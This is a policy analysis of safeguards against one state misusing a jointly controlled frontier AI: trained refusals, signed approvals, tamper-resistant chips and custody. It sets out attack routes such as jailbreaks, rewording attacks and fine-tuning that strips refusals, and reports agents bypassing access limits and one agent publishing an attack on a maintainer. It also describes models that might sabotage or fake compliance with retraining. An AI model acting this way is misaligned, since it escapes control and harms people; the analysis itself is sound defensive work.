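# Stopping one state from using a shared frontier AI alone: checks in the model, the chips and the custody arrangements

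## The arrangement to be protected and the ways one member could break it

Several states could build and run a frontier artificial intelligence (AI) system together and agree that each needs the others' approval to use it for certain purposes, such as breaking into another country's computer networks, designing weapons, or training a more powerful successor. Such arrangements have only been proposed so far, and their designers must decide how to stop a state that later changes its mind. Developers can train the model to refuse unapproved requests. Chip makers can build hardware that will not run a computation without the right signatures. The states can also divide up the files, buildings, keys and off-switches so that none of them holds everything it needs to act alone.

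A *member* is a state that has joined the arrangement and shares control of the system. A *determined member* is willing to commit the money, skill, legal power and force of a state to using the system without the others' approval. A *host* is a member whose territory contains the data centres or the model.

### Weights, chips and data centres

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of its time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". When someone types a request, chips turn it into numbers, use the weights to calculate a result, and turn that result back into text.

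The weights are a file of moderate size. The size of one near-frontier model is public because the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights in July 2026. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which at about half a byte each comes to 1.4 terabytes. The computing vendor Yotta Labs (2026) gives the actual download as 1.56 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry it in about 21 minutes.

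AI chips are processors that do many multiplications at once; most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Using a finished model takes few of them. According to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the cloud firm Vast.ai, one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has the memory and speed to run Moonshot's model, although Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to serve it. Training takes vastly more, which is why data centres have grown so large. Epoch AI, a research group, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator and hardware specialised for AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the biggest on its list in November 2026 could draw about 1,037 megawatts; the city of San Diego averages about 800.

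Running the model takes both its weights and chips. Whoever has both can run it without anyone's permission, because the owner of the machine can eventually remove any lock built into the file. Someone who steals the weights gains, in RAND's words, a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A joint arrangement therefore has to keep every member from holding readable weights and chips it can use freely at the same time, and a single rack of chips can be enough.

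### The Intelsat for AGI proposal

One unusually specific design is the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, which the research organisation Forethought published on 26 January 2026. In the plan, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought modelled the plan on Intelsat, the international project that developed the first global satellite communications network.

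Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the supply of advanced chips. The founders would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. Members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10^27 operations.

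Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to off-switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, "if technically feasible", so that several would have to agree to decrypt them. The model specification, which sets out how the AI should behave, would forbid loyalty to any single country or person.

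In Forethought's plan, the off-switches and the divided weights are both meant to guard against defection by the United States, the largest host. For example, the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

It also gives that host, the United States, a majority of votes, so it could decide most matters alone. Only a short list of major decisions needs wider consent, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what constraints go into its specification. This makes the technical problem harder, because the lock must let the United States run the system day to day while still blocking a few particular acts. A lock that stopped all use until nine governments had signed would be fairly simple to specify. The draft treaty also barely specifies which acts to block. The closest it comes to a list of forbidden uses is a promise to cooperating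 non-members that nobody will use the AI to violate a country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its soil.

Forethought describes the note as more like work in progress than its usual publications, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author concedes that the United States might refuse the off-switches. In another footnote, the author says he has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to get AI systems to behave as intended. The plan still works as a test case because it names the members, the sites and the switches, which makes it possible to examine what each would actually stop.

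### Three places to put a check

The three kinds of check differ in the information they work from and in what they can block.

| Check | Information it works from | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level: a trained disposition to refuse certain actions unless the required members have approved | The content of the request and whatever context comes with it | A particular answer or action |
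| Chip-level: a mechanism in or around the chip that enforces rules the members have signed | Which software or model is loaded, how much computation it does, whether a valid signature is present | The whole computation |
| Custody: an arrangement of people, sites, keys and off-switches | Who enters, what leaves, who asks for a key | Physical access, decryption, electric power |

Only the model-level check uses the meaning of a request. A chip can verify a signature and count operations, but it can't easily distinguish designing a vaccine from designing a pathogen. A guard can stop a disk at the door but won't notice an authorised employee typing a forbidden question. The model has only its input to go on, so it may be unable to tell a forged approval from a real one unless some outside mechanism authenticates the real one.

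### Seven routes open to a determined member

Much of the work on securing frontier models focuses on theft by outsiders, such as criminal groups or foreign intelligence services. A member state already has lawful accounts on the system, its own citizens on the staff, and probably a copy of the security plans. If it is a host, it also has the building on its territory, under its own police and courts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites an earlier RAND finding that keeping weights from a motivated state may be impossible without a government's help. In a joint project, the government giving that help could itself be the threat. Forethought's draft treaty calls a model secure if it cannot be stolen "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks" and cannot realistically be altered into an unsafe one, but a member with authorized physical access would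 not need a cyberattack.

The seven routes below keep their numbers throughout.

1. *Instruct the model through ordinary access.* Officials log in and ask. They can lie about the purpose, cut the task into harmless-looking pieces, claim an approval that nobody gave, or use a *jailbreak*, an input built to get round the model's refusals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably out of reach for every developer at present.

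2. *Retrain it.* A further, much smaller round of training can strip out a refusal and leave the model's abilities largely intact. The member needs the weights in readable form and some chips, or else control of the project's own training service.

3. *Copy the weights.* The original stays where it was, so nothing goes missing, and no later decision by the other members can call the copy back.

4. *Seize the data centre.* This is mainly a host's route. Troops or police take over a site where the chips are already running and the weights may already be decrypted in memory.

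5. *Tamper with the chips, or run the model on chips outside the scheme.* A state laboratory can open and modify hardware at leisure. It can also leave the controlled chips alone and put copied weights on others. The number of chips then limits how much use the member gets. One server might answer a handful of weapons questions, while running thousands of AI agents around the clock would take a far larger installation.

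6. *Compel the developer, the chip maker or their staff by law.* Two American cases from 2026 show what this looks like. In February, as reported in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The act lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts, and a senior official said the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards. That was a threat, and its legal footing was doubtful: a defence consultant told Axios that Anthropic could argue in court that the act does not cover custom-built software.

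The June case went further. On the evening of 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted, citizens of allied states. Anthropic could not readily sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. If it had been able to sort them, the United States would have kept frontier models that its allies had lost. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later. Bove (2026) reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's account that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. The shared project's specification forbids loyalty to one country, so the other eight founders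 would want to know what such work involved.

7. *Build or obtain another model.* The member leaves the shared system alone and gets a comparable one elsewhere. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new releases, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, against 58 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot had promised to publish its weights by 4 November 2026. A member could also build its own with what its people learned inside the project. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of the know-how behind these systems.

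A determined member would probably combine several of these routes, for example by copying the weights, retraining the copy and running it on its own chips. Some members have more routes open to them than others. In the Intelsat for AGI plan, all seven are open to the United States, because it hosts half the computing power and the three companies Forethought names as possible contractors all have major operations under American law. New Zealand might host no computing power and have no developer to compel, which would leave it mostly with its accounts, its staff on the project and whatever it could download.

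### Preventing, detecting and delaying

A check *prevents* a use if the attempt fails. It *detects* the use if the other members find out, and it *delays* the use if the attempt works but takes longer. People often discuss safeguards as if only prevention counted. Against an adversary with a state's resources and no deadline, though, many locks are really delays, and a delay is worth something only if the other members learn of the attempt and can act before it runs out. The time they need to detect a breach and act on it is the *response time*:

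delay > response time

The inequality gives very different results for different routes. A member copying the weights over a fast line might need 21 minutes. If the others take a day to notice and another to agree on a response, they will have found out too late to do much, because an off-switch at the data centre does not disable a copy on a drive in a ministry safe.

Training a new frontier model would take far more chips and time. An H100, Nvidia's older standard AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^27 operations, the limit in Forethought's draft, would then take around three months on 300,000 such chips, the capacity Epoch AI gives for the record-holding site of June 2025. On 64 chips it would take more than a thousand years. A member without a suitable site would have to build one first. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*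 reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but Epoch finds and tracks them from satellite images and building permits, so the other members could reasonably hope for months of warning. They would have no such warning if the member downloaded a model that somebody else had trained.

### Negative and positive control

Specialists in nuclear weapons have long distinguished two things a control system must do. *Negative control* means that nobody can use the weapon without proper authority. *Positive control* means that the weapon works when the proper authority orders its use. De Andreis and Calogero (1995), in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, describe an "inherent tension" between them: the more effort goes into guarding against improper use, the slower and harder legitimate use becomes. In their example, storing warheads apart from their missiles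 protects against theft, accident and misreading of the enemy's intentions, but also makes it harder to carry out a lawful order quickly.

A shared AI system involves the same trade-off, which may cause problems more often in civilian use because the members would want to use the system every day. If each of nine leaderships holds a working off-switch, negative control is strong, but any one government can deprive the other eight of the system in the middle of a crisis, or by mistake. States dislike depending on something that another party can turn off. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon called reliance on Anthropic unworkable that year because the firm might "pull the plug" at any time.

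Under Forethought's fallback for an unwilling United States, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only that fraction. The United States could then rely on its share whatever the other founders did, because they would have no way to shut those chips down.

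## Training the model to refuse one member acting alone

Developers already train their models to refuse some requests, so the members could start by having the model trained to refuse to carry out certain acts for one member unless enough of the others have approved. The developer would write the rule down, train the model on examples of it, give the model a reliable way to check for approval, and test the result.

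### Building the refusal

The rule would go in the model specification, which developers use as a guide when they train the model. The specification would have to list the acts that need approval and set how many members must approve each one. A requirement such as "any five of the nine founders" is a *threshold rule*, usually written *k of n*. The specification would also have to cover what the model should do when it is unsure whether an act is on the list, and which instruction it should follow when a member's own law requires something that the joint rule forbids.

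Listing the acts precisely is difficult, because "breaking into another country's networks" covers a huge range of techniques and people keep inventing more. The specification could use a general standard instead. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in an AXRP podcast interview (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*) that a model can work with terms like "reasonable" or "in good faith" much as people do, although nobody has defined them mathematically.

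The developer then trains the model to follow the text by giving it many example requests and rewarding the right response to each. The most useful examples would probably be pairs of requests for the same operation that differ only in whether it has a valid approval, which member asks for it, or whether the target is a foreign network or the member's own. If the examples contained only refusals, the model might learn to refuse all security work, including work that every member wanted. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) warns that overly cautious rules reduce productivity, which makes them easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

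The third step is for the members to check approvals outside the conversation, because the model cannot tell a false claim of approval from a true one. Each member could keep a secret signing key and publish a matching key that anyone can use to check its signatures. To approve an operation, a member would sign a short document naming the requester, the target, the permitted actions and an expiry date. A separate program would verify the signatures, count them, and pass the result to the model through a channel that users cannot write to. Changing any word of the document would invalidate the signatures, so nobody could reuse an approval for one target against another.

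The weak point is the server that runs the checking program. A host that controls the server could replace the checking program with one that always reports five valid signatures. Having the model check the signatures with its own software tools would not help much, because those tools run on the same server. The trained refusal can therefore restrain a member that logs in from outside much more effectively than one that controls the software around the model.

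Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make the model break its rules, and that auditors with access to the model's internals and training data look for hidden loyalties. It also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that anyone can notice a later change. In a joint project, the members would make good testers, since each has a reason to look for requests that the model grants to someone else.

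### A cyber operation without approval

Suppose the rule requires five of nine members to approve any offensive cyber operation. An official at one member's intelligence agency asks the model to break into the network of a port operator in a non-member country and keep hidden access to it. To apply the rule, the model has to establish four things.

- **Whether this is an attack.** The official might say that the port has asked for a security test. The early work would look much the same either way, since, as Forethought notes, people have to find a vulnerability before they can patch it. The model would need the owner's consent to arrive through an authenticated channel too.
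- **Whether the target is real.** The official might call it a training exercise.
- **Which member is asking.** The login system can supply this, and it matters because members may have different permissions.
- **Whether an approval exists and fits.** Five signatures on last month's operation against a different port would not count.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic also edited the record of one incident so that it held stronger signs of a real setting, and tested Claude Mythos 5 on the edited version. The model acknowledged that real-world harm had become more likely, but it took offensive steps anyway. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to attack anything. But the intelligence official would be instructing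 the model to attack, so the training examples would need to include many cases in which someone presents a real target as an exercise.

If the members' approval is missing, the model should decline, tell the official what is missing, and do none of the preparatory work, such as mapping the port's network. It could still help secure the member's own ports. If the approval covers only reconnaissance, the model should stop there. If the members withdraw approval halfway through, the model should stop and report what access it already has.

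The model should also tell the other members when one of them requests an unapproved operation. Forethought recommends setting up AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, and a joint project could do the same. A refusal blocks only one attempt, and an official can reword the request and try again. An alert lets the other members start responding before an attempt succeeds, although false alarms would strain relations between governments.

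The distinctive advantage of trained refusal is that the model could agree to patch the port's network and refuse to break into it, even if both jobs used the same chips and the same amount of computation. But the model can judge a job's purpose only from what it sees. Forethought points out that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions, and therefore wants people to review the logs as well. A member might also forge approvals, split the job into innocent-looking tasks, have the model build a successor without the rule, or take control of the team that trains the model.

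### The case for rules against seizing power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the fullest case for building political limits of this kind into models. They note that even dictators have depended on other people. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse to take part in a coup, and someone who expects refusals may never attempt one. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle.

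They therefore want models to be able to refuse, as people can. Their proposed rules would have AI systems follow the law, stay out of military coups and illegal cyber operations, and refuse to help anyone bypass an AI project's security or plant a secret loyalty in another model. They would put these rules in model specifications and in contracts between AI companies and governments. The argument applies fairly directly to a shared system. A government that wanted to use it without the other members' knowledge would once have needed many analysts and engineers to keep quiet, but if the model does their work, its refusal may be the only one still possible.

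One objection is that a powerful leader could remove the rules. Forethought concedes that this is a real risk, but replies that removing the rules becomes harder as they become established and well justified, and that some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. In a joint project, removing the rules would also require retraining the model, which the other members might notice if it happened on shared servers.

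The law can also be unclear. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the US Constitution provides for an army and a navy but does not mention an air force, and that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson accepted that even a careful rule requiring an AI to obey the law might lock in too much. He suggested that the AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Nine governments have separate legal systems and no common supreme court, so a joint project would have to create an equivalent, perhaps a panel whose likely ruling the model could predict.

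People also object that private companies should not decide which orders from an elected government a model will follow. Andrew Hall, a political scientist who tests models on authoritarian requests, sets out this view in *The Dictatorship Eval* and thinks it partly right. The objection is weaker against a joint rule, because the governments would have written it themselves. A new government might still say it never agreed to what its predecessor signed.

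*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's published specification as saying that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's as saying that its models should not erode civic participation. Neither requires joint approval. An operation that an elected government ordered under its own law could easily pass as legitimate even if the other eight members had never heard of it. The members would have to add a requirement for joint approval and train the model separately to follow it.

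### How models respond to requests for power

The existing tests measure whether models refuse to help people gain power over others. This is a related behaviour, so the results give some idea of how reliable a joint rule could be.

Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, such as one to build a system for identifying protest organisers by facial recognition. Grok 4 complied with half of the direct requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine programming help on software whose code made its authoritarian purpose obvious, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

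This is a serious problem in the port example, because a member's engineers could give the model a half-finished intrusion tool and ask it to fix an error. Training may help. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had begun training and testing Claude on his scenarios and that the new Opus 4.8 did better on them. Improvement on scenarios used in training is weaker evidence than improvement on new ones, so Hall wants future scenarios kept secret.

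Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, built on Hall's work, using 96 authoritarian requests in English, Chinese and French. The requests covered eight subjects, including military coups, election manipulation and mass surveillance, with twelve on each. The researchers compared direct refusals on a subset of 58. On a separate set of 144 political requests, they used a program to reword each refused request, with up to 64 attempts, and counted how often it obtained the content.

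| Model | Direct requests refused, English | Refusals overcome, English | Refusals overcome, Chinese | Refusals overcome, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 8.3% | 31.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 15.6% | 38.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 63.6% | 60.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 67.6% | 38.5% | 50.7% |
| Doubao | 96.6% | 69.4% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 73.6% | 84.4% | 77.1% |
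| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 87.5% | 57.6% | 26.6% |

How often a model refused direct requests was a poor guide to whether it would still refuse when they were reworded. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, refused almost every direct request, but rewording overcame most of its refusals in all three languages. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted rewording much better in English, but its failure rate almost quadrupled in Chinese. A member could choose whichever language worked best, so testers would have to cover every language the model understands.

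Even the best figure in the table would leave a determined member with good odds. Suppose it had twenty possible targets, any one of which would serve its purpose, and each refusal had an independent 8.3% chance of giving way. The chance that at least one gave way would be

1 − (1 − 0.083)^20 ≈ 0.82,

or 82%. If the refusals tended to hold or fail together, the chance would be lower. The search would also be conspicuous: twenty requests with up to 64 attempts each could put 1,280 suspicious messages in the logs. If the other members received those logs promptly, they might well act before the member succeeded.

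Liu and colleagues also found that the country named in a request could change the answer. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity in sets of three, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, with only the place names and the name of the government changed. The four main Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of those about foreign democracies. Kimi K2.6, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels in the Chinese version. The gap was smaller for American models, which refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies.

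A shared model might therefore have national sensitivities that its developer never wrote into the joint specification. It might also fail to act on distinctions that it can make. When the researchers asked the Chinese-developed models only to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95.2% of the plain political criticism as involving no organising, yet those models still refused some of it. A model could likewise understand that an operation needs approval and go ahead without it, so testing only whether it can explain the rule would prove little.

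Martorell and colleagues looked more directly at whether a person's nationality affects the help they get. They wrote 576 requests of three kinds: to gain power without taking it from anyone, to make someone else lose power, and to take power from someone else. They added 192 requests that shifted no power but were of a kind models often refuse. They gave all the requests to 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, then repeated the experiment with different nationalities for the person asking and the person or group affected.

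When requests mentioned no nationalities, the models refused 3.1% of those to gain power, 14.5% of those to take power away from others, and 23.6% of those to take others' power for oneself. The order was the same for every model. For the last kind, the models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society, so they responded to the political meaning of a request. They still gave at least some help with most requests to take power from a society, though many of the requests were innocent, since none specified an improper method and some concerned fiction.

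Nationality had a small but measurable effect. In pairings that set the American side against the Chinese side, swapping the two changed the overall refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. The odds of refusal were about 16% lower for requests to take power from the United States than for requests by an American user to take power from someone else. American and Chinese models both showed this pattern. But when the request was to gain power at nobody's expense, the models refused American users less often.

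Nine governments that had promised each other equal treatment would probably object if the model refused one nationality even slightly more often than another. A member could also exploit the difference by claiming the nationality the model refused least. A verified login would prevent the false claim, and testers could measure the remaining bias by swapping nationalities, as Martorell and colleagues did. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so a model that reasons before acting might behave differently.

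A tendency to obey rules would only partly help. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people evade rules, even when the rules come from an illegitimate authority. Such a model might follow the joint rule faithfully, but it might also defer to a host that had taken over the site and forbidden the staff to contact the other members.

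Models sometimes get around restrictions without being asked to. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to escape the limits on its web-browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. A missing approval is also a restriction, and an agent under pressure to finish its task might look for a way around it, even if the official who assigned the task did not intend to break the rule. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded in part with a barrier outside the model, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

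### What survives once a member holds the weights

In all these tests, the testers sent requests to a model that someone else had trained, and did not alter it. A member with its own copy of the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models with nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering, they searched for the settings that did the most damage to the safeguards while lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They measured the damage on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the model gives fuller and more convincing answers to harmful requests. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, and most of the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

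These models are small by current standards, but the safeguards did no better in the few tests Hossain and colleagues ran on larger ones. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93. Further training weakened the safeguards somewhat even when the material was harmless. A member might therefore damage the joint rule by accident while adapting the model to, say, its tax system, so the project would need to retest the refusal after every round of retraining.

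Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences meant to make a model's refusal withstand tampering, which is the usual proposal, and none withstood the full-strength attacks. One defended model, published by the defence's inventors, did reduce the worst-case score by 0.12. But it scored about 0.18 on the general test before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model, so the defence had destroyed much of the general ability that made the model worth protecting.

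The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. Tuning one of them cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, and by less on others. That could be useful against a careless or poorly equipped attacker, but it offers little protection against a state, which can run the full-strength attack.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that inventors of defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile retraining. When outsiders test the defences, the best resist only several hundred steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

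A frontier model would cost more to retrain than a small one. Suppose retraining a model with 8 billion parameters costs $50. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many, so retraining it would cost about $17,500 if the cost rose in proportion. The true figure could differ a great deal, but this estimate would have to be too low by a factor of many thousands before the cost mattered to a government already willing to steal the weights. Retraining would also take far too little time for the other members to detect the breach and agree on a response.

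Casper and colleagues suggest that developers might get stronger resistance by applying these methods for much longer, or during the model's original training. A member cannot unlock knowledge that the model never learned, and Casper and colleagues also report that leaving whole fields of science out of the training data has produced more durable safeguards than training a model to refuse.

The members of a joint project want the model to have dangerous skills so that they can use them together. Removing its knowledge of cyber attacks would prevent approved operations as well as forbidden ones, and would probably remove much of its ability to defend networks. Someone may also be able to supply the missing knowledge later. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook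 or a scientific paper. Leaving knowledge out suits acts that the members want to ban altogether, such as designing biological weapons. If they want to allow an act only by agreement, they need to ensure that no member holds readable weights on its own.

### Which retraining the model should accept

A member without the weights might still have access to the project's training service, which the members will need to correct the model's mistakes. They therefore have to decide how the model should respond to attempts to retrain it. If it accepts any retraining, one member with access can remove the joint rule. If it accepts only jointly approved retraining, it has to tell which overseers are legitimate and resist the others.

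A model can decline to write the code or prepare the examples for retraining it, and it can warn the other members, but it cannot directly prevent someone from changing its weights. A model trained to resist more strongly might sabotage the training code, or it might pretend during training that the change had worked and then return to its old behaviour.

This active resistance would be dangerous because the model might be wrong about who was entitled to correct it. The approval service could break down, a member could lose its key during an emergency, or the model might have learned a distorted version of the rule. In any of these cases, the model would deceive the people trying to repair it. Tests would also become less trustworthy, since a model that behaved well in them could be either accepting its overseers or hiding something from them.

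There are already signs that this risk is real. Anthropic (2026) describes simulations it ran to look for serious misbehaviour by AI agents built on models from six developers. It also recounts a real incident in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an AI agent's proposed code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Training a model to defy some of its human overseers could make behaviour like this harder to control.

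It would also do little to help the members, because a member holding the weights can make many copies, retrain each one differently, and discard those that still resist. Hossain and colleagues did something similar when they tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method and kept the most harmful result.

A safer design would have the model refuse to help with unapproved retraining and report it, without deceiving anyone or interfering with the retraining. Forethought's rule against helping people circumvent security or insert secret loyalties has roughly the same scope. The power to block retraining would lie outside the model, in a training service that requires the members' signatures and in chips that run only approved weights.

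The model should halt when any one member tells it to, without joint approval, even though this lets a single government interrupt everyone's work. The members can restart a model stopped by mistake, but they may be unable to correct one that has learned to ignore them.

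## Building the joint rule into the chips

Chips that ran only approved weights would stop a host from swapping out the program that checks approvals, and would stop a member from retraining the model on the project's own machines. The trained refusal is weak against both. No chip on sale enforces rules for several governments in this way. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) worked out the most developed design, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (flexHEG), for the British research funder ARIA in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

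### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The design seals each AI chip, or a small group of them, in an enclosure with a small extra computer called the *guarantee processor*. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, so it can inspect them, encrypt what leaves and cut the chip off. The guarantee processor's blueprints would be public so that each member's engineers could search it for backdoors. They could hardly do this with the AI chip, because its design is a trade secret.

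Manufacturers could build the guarantee processor into the AI chip or add it later. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think the network card is a promising place for it, since servers already use one to exchange data and another firm could supply a replacement card. They estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends to the wider data centre would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of its computing power, and that encrypting the much faster links between neighbouring chips would take about 3%.

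The enclosure protects both processors from anyone who tries to open it. Its wall could have a fine conducting mesh embedded in it. Cutting or drilling changes the mesh's electrical properties, and sensors respond by wiping the secret keys inside. They could also destroy the chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Cooling makes the enclosure harder to secure, because a single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and the air or liquid that removes it has to pass through the wall.

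The guarantee processor uses one of the secret keys to sign statements about what the chip is doing, such as which model it has loaded. This is called *attestation*, and the other members can check the statements from abroad. Chips can also pool their records, so a data centre could prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10^27 operations without revealing the exact number. If someone breaks into the enclosure and the key disappears, the chip can no longer sign anything, which gives the other members a reason to send inspectors.

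Verification requires nothing more of the hardware. To enforce rules as well, the guarantee processor needs a rule set in its *firmware*, the basic software that controls a device. It must also reject any new firmware that lacks the required states' signatures. Phones and laptops already work much like this, except that only the manufacturer signs.

### One rule change, from draft to expiry

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a simple signing procedure. Suppose the nine founders in Forethought's plan adopt it. Version 7 of the firmware allows the chips to run the project's current model and expires on 31 March. In February the project finishes a new model, so it drafts version 8, which adds that model to the approved list.

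1. Each government inspects the draft and, if it agrees, signs it with its private key. The factory loaded the nine matching public keys into every guarantee processor during assembly.
2. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures. If all nine are valid and the version number is higher than the installed one, it installs version 8 and will not accept version 7 again.
3. Version 8 has its own expiry date, perhaps three months away, and an internal clock enforces it. A member therefore cannot keep an old, looser rule indefinitely by declining to update.
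4. If one government refuses to sign, version 8 fails. Any five of the nine can then extend version 7, and work continues under the old rule.
5. If fewer than five sign the extension, version 7 expires. The chips then either stop or fall back on a *baseline rule*, a minimal set of permissions that nobody can take away. It might allow any computation on a very small group of chips, along with models that the members have permanently approved.

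One government can therefore block a change to the rules, but stopping the machines takes five. If there were only three signatories, two could stop the machines, and Aarne and Petrie warn that those two could threaten to do so to extract concessions from the third. They still expect there to be few signatories, because each additional one slows agreement and a new restriction can go no further than the most risk-tolerant signatory will accept. Smaller states might have to share a signature.

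The members could instead accept any update that five of the nine had signed. But then five governments could pass a rule that slowed the chips of a sixth, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. A veto would fit poorly with Forethought's plan, which gives the United States a majority of votes on most matters. If firmware needed all nine signatures, New Zealand would have as much power over it as the United States. The United States might accept that for a short list of permanent limits, but probably not for routine updates.

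Governments could also use the extension procedure to cheat. After all nine have signed a stricter version 8, five of them could secretly extend version 7 and keep using it in a data centre of their own. The chips there could not detect that version 8 existed. The members could require every chip to attest to its version, although a government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. They could also keep each signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs, making it hard to issue two conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that device to future research.

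The baseline rule may have to wait, because if it had a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a fix. Early versions of the hardware would probably just stop working when their firmware expired.

### Verification, binding rules, licences and region locks

The members could use the same hardware in several ways.

| Setting | What the chip does | What happens if a member breaks the rule | Who gains power |
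|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Signs statements about what it has run | The chip keeps working, but the member cannot prove that it complied | Nobody directly |
| Binding rules | Blocks any computation outside the signed rules | The computation does not run | The states that sign rule changes |
| Operating licence | Stops when a temporary permit runs out | The others withhold the next permit | Whoever issues permits |
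| Region lock | Stops unless a trusted server nearby answers quickly | Moving the chip disables it | Whoever runs the servers |

Verification alone works only if the other members can punish a breach and the threat of punishment deters one. Relying on it is reasonable for a three-month training run, since the others would have time to object, impose sanctions or start their own run. It is much less useful against a cyber operation that might be over before anyone reads the records. Binding rules prevent the breach itself, as long as someone can write them precisely enough for a machine to check.

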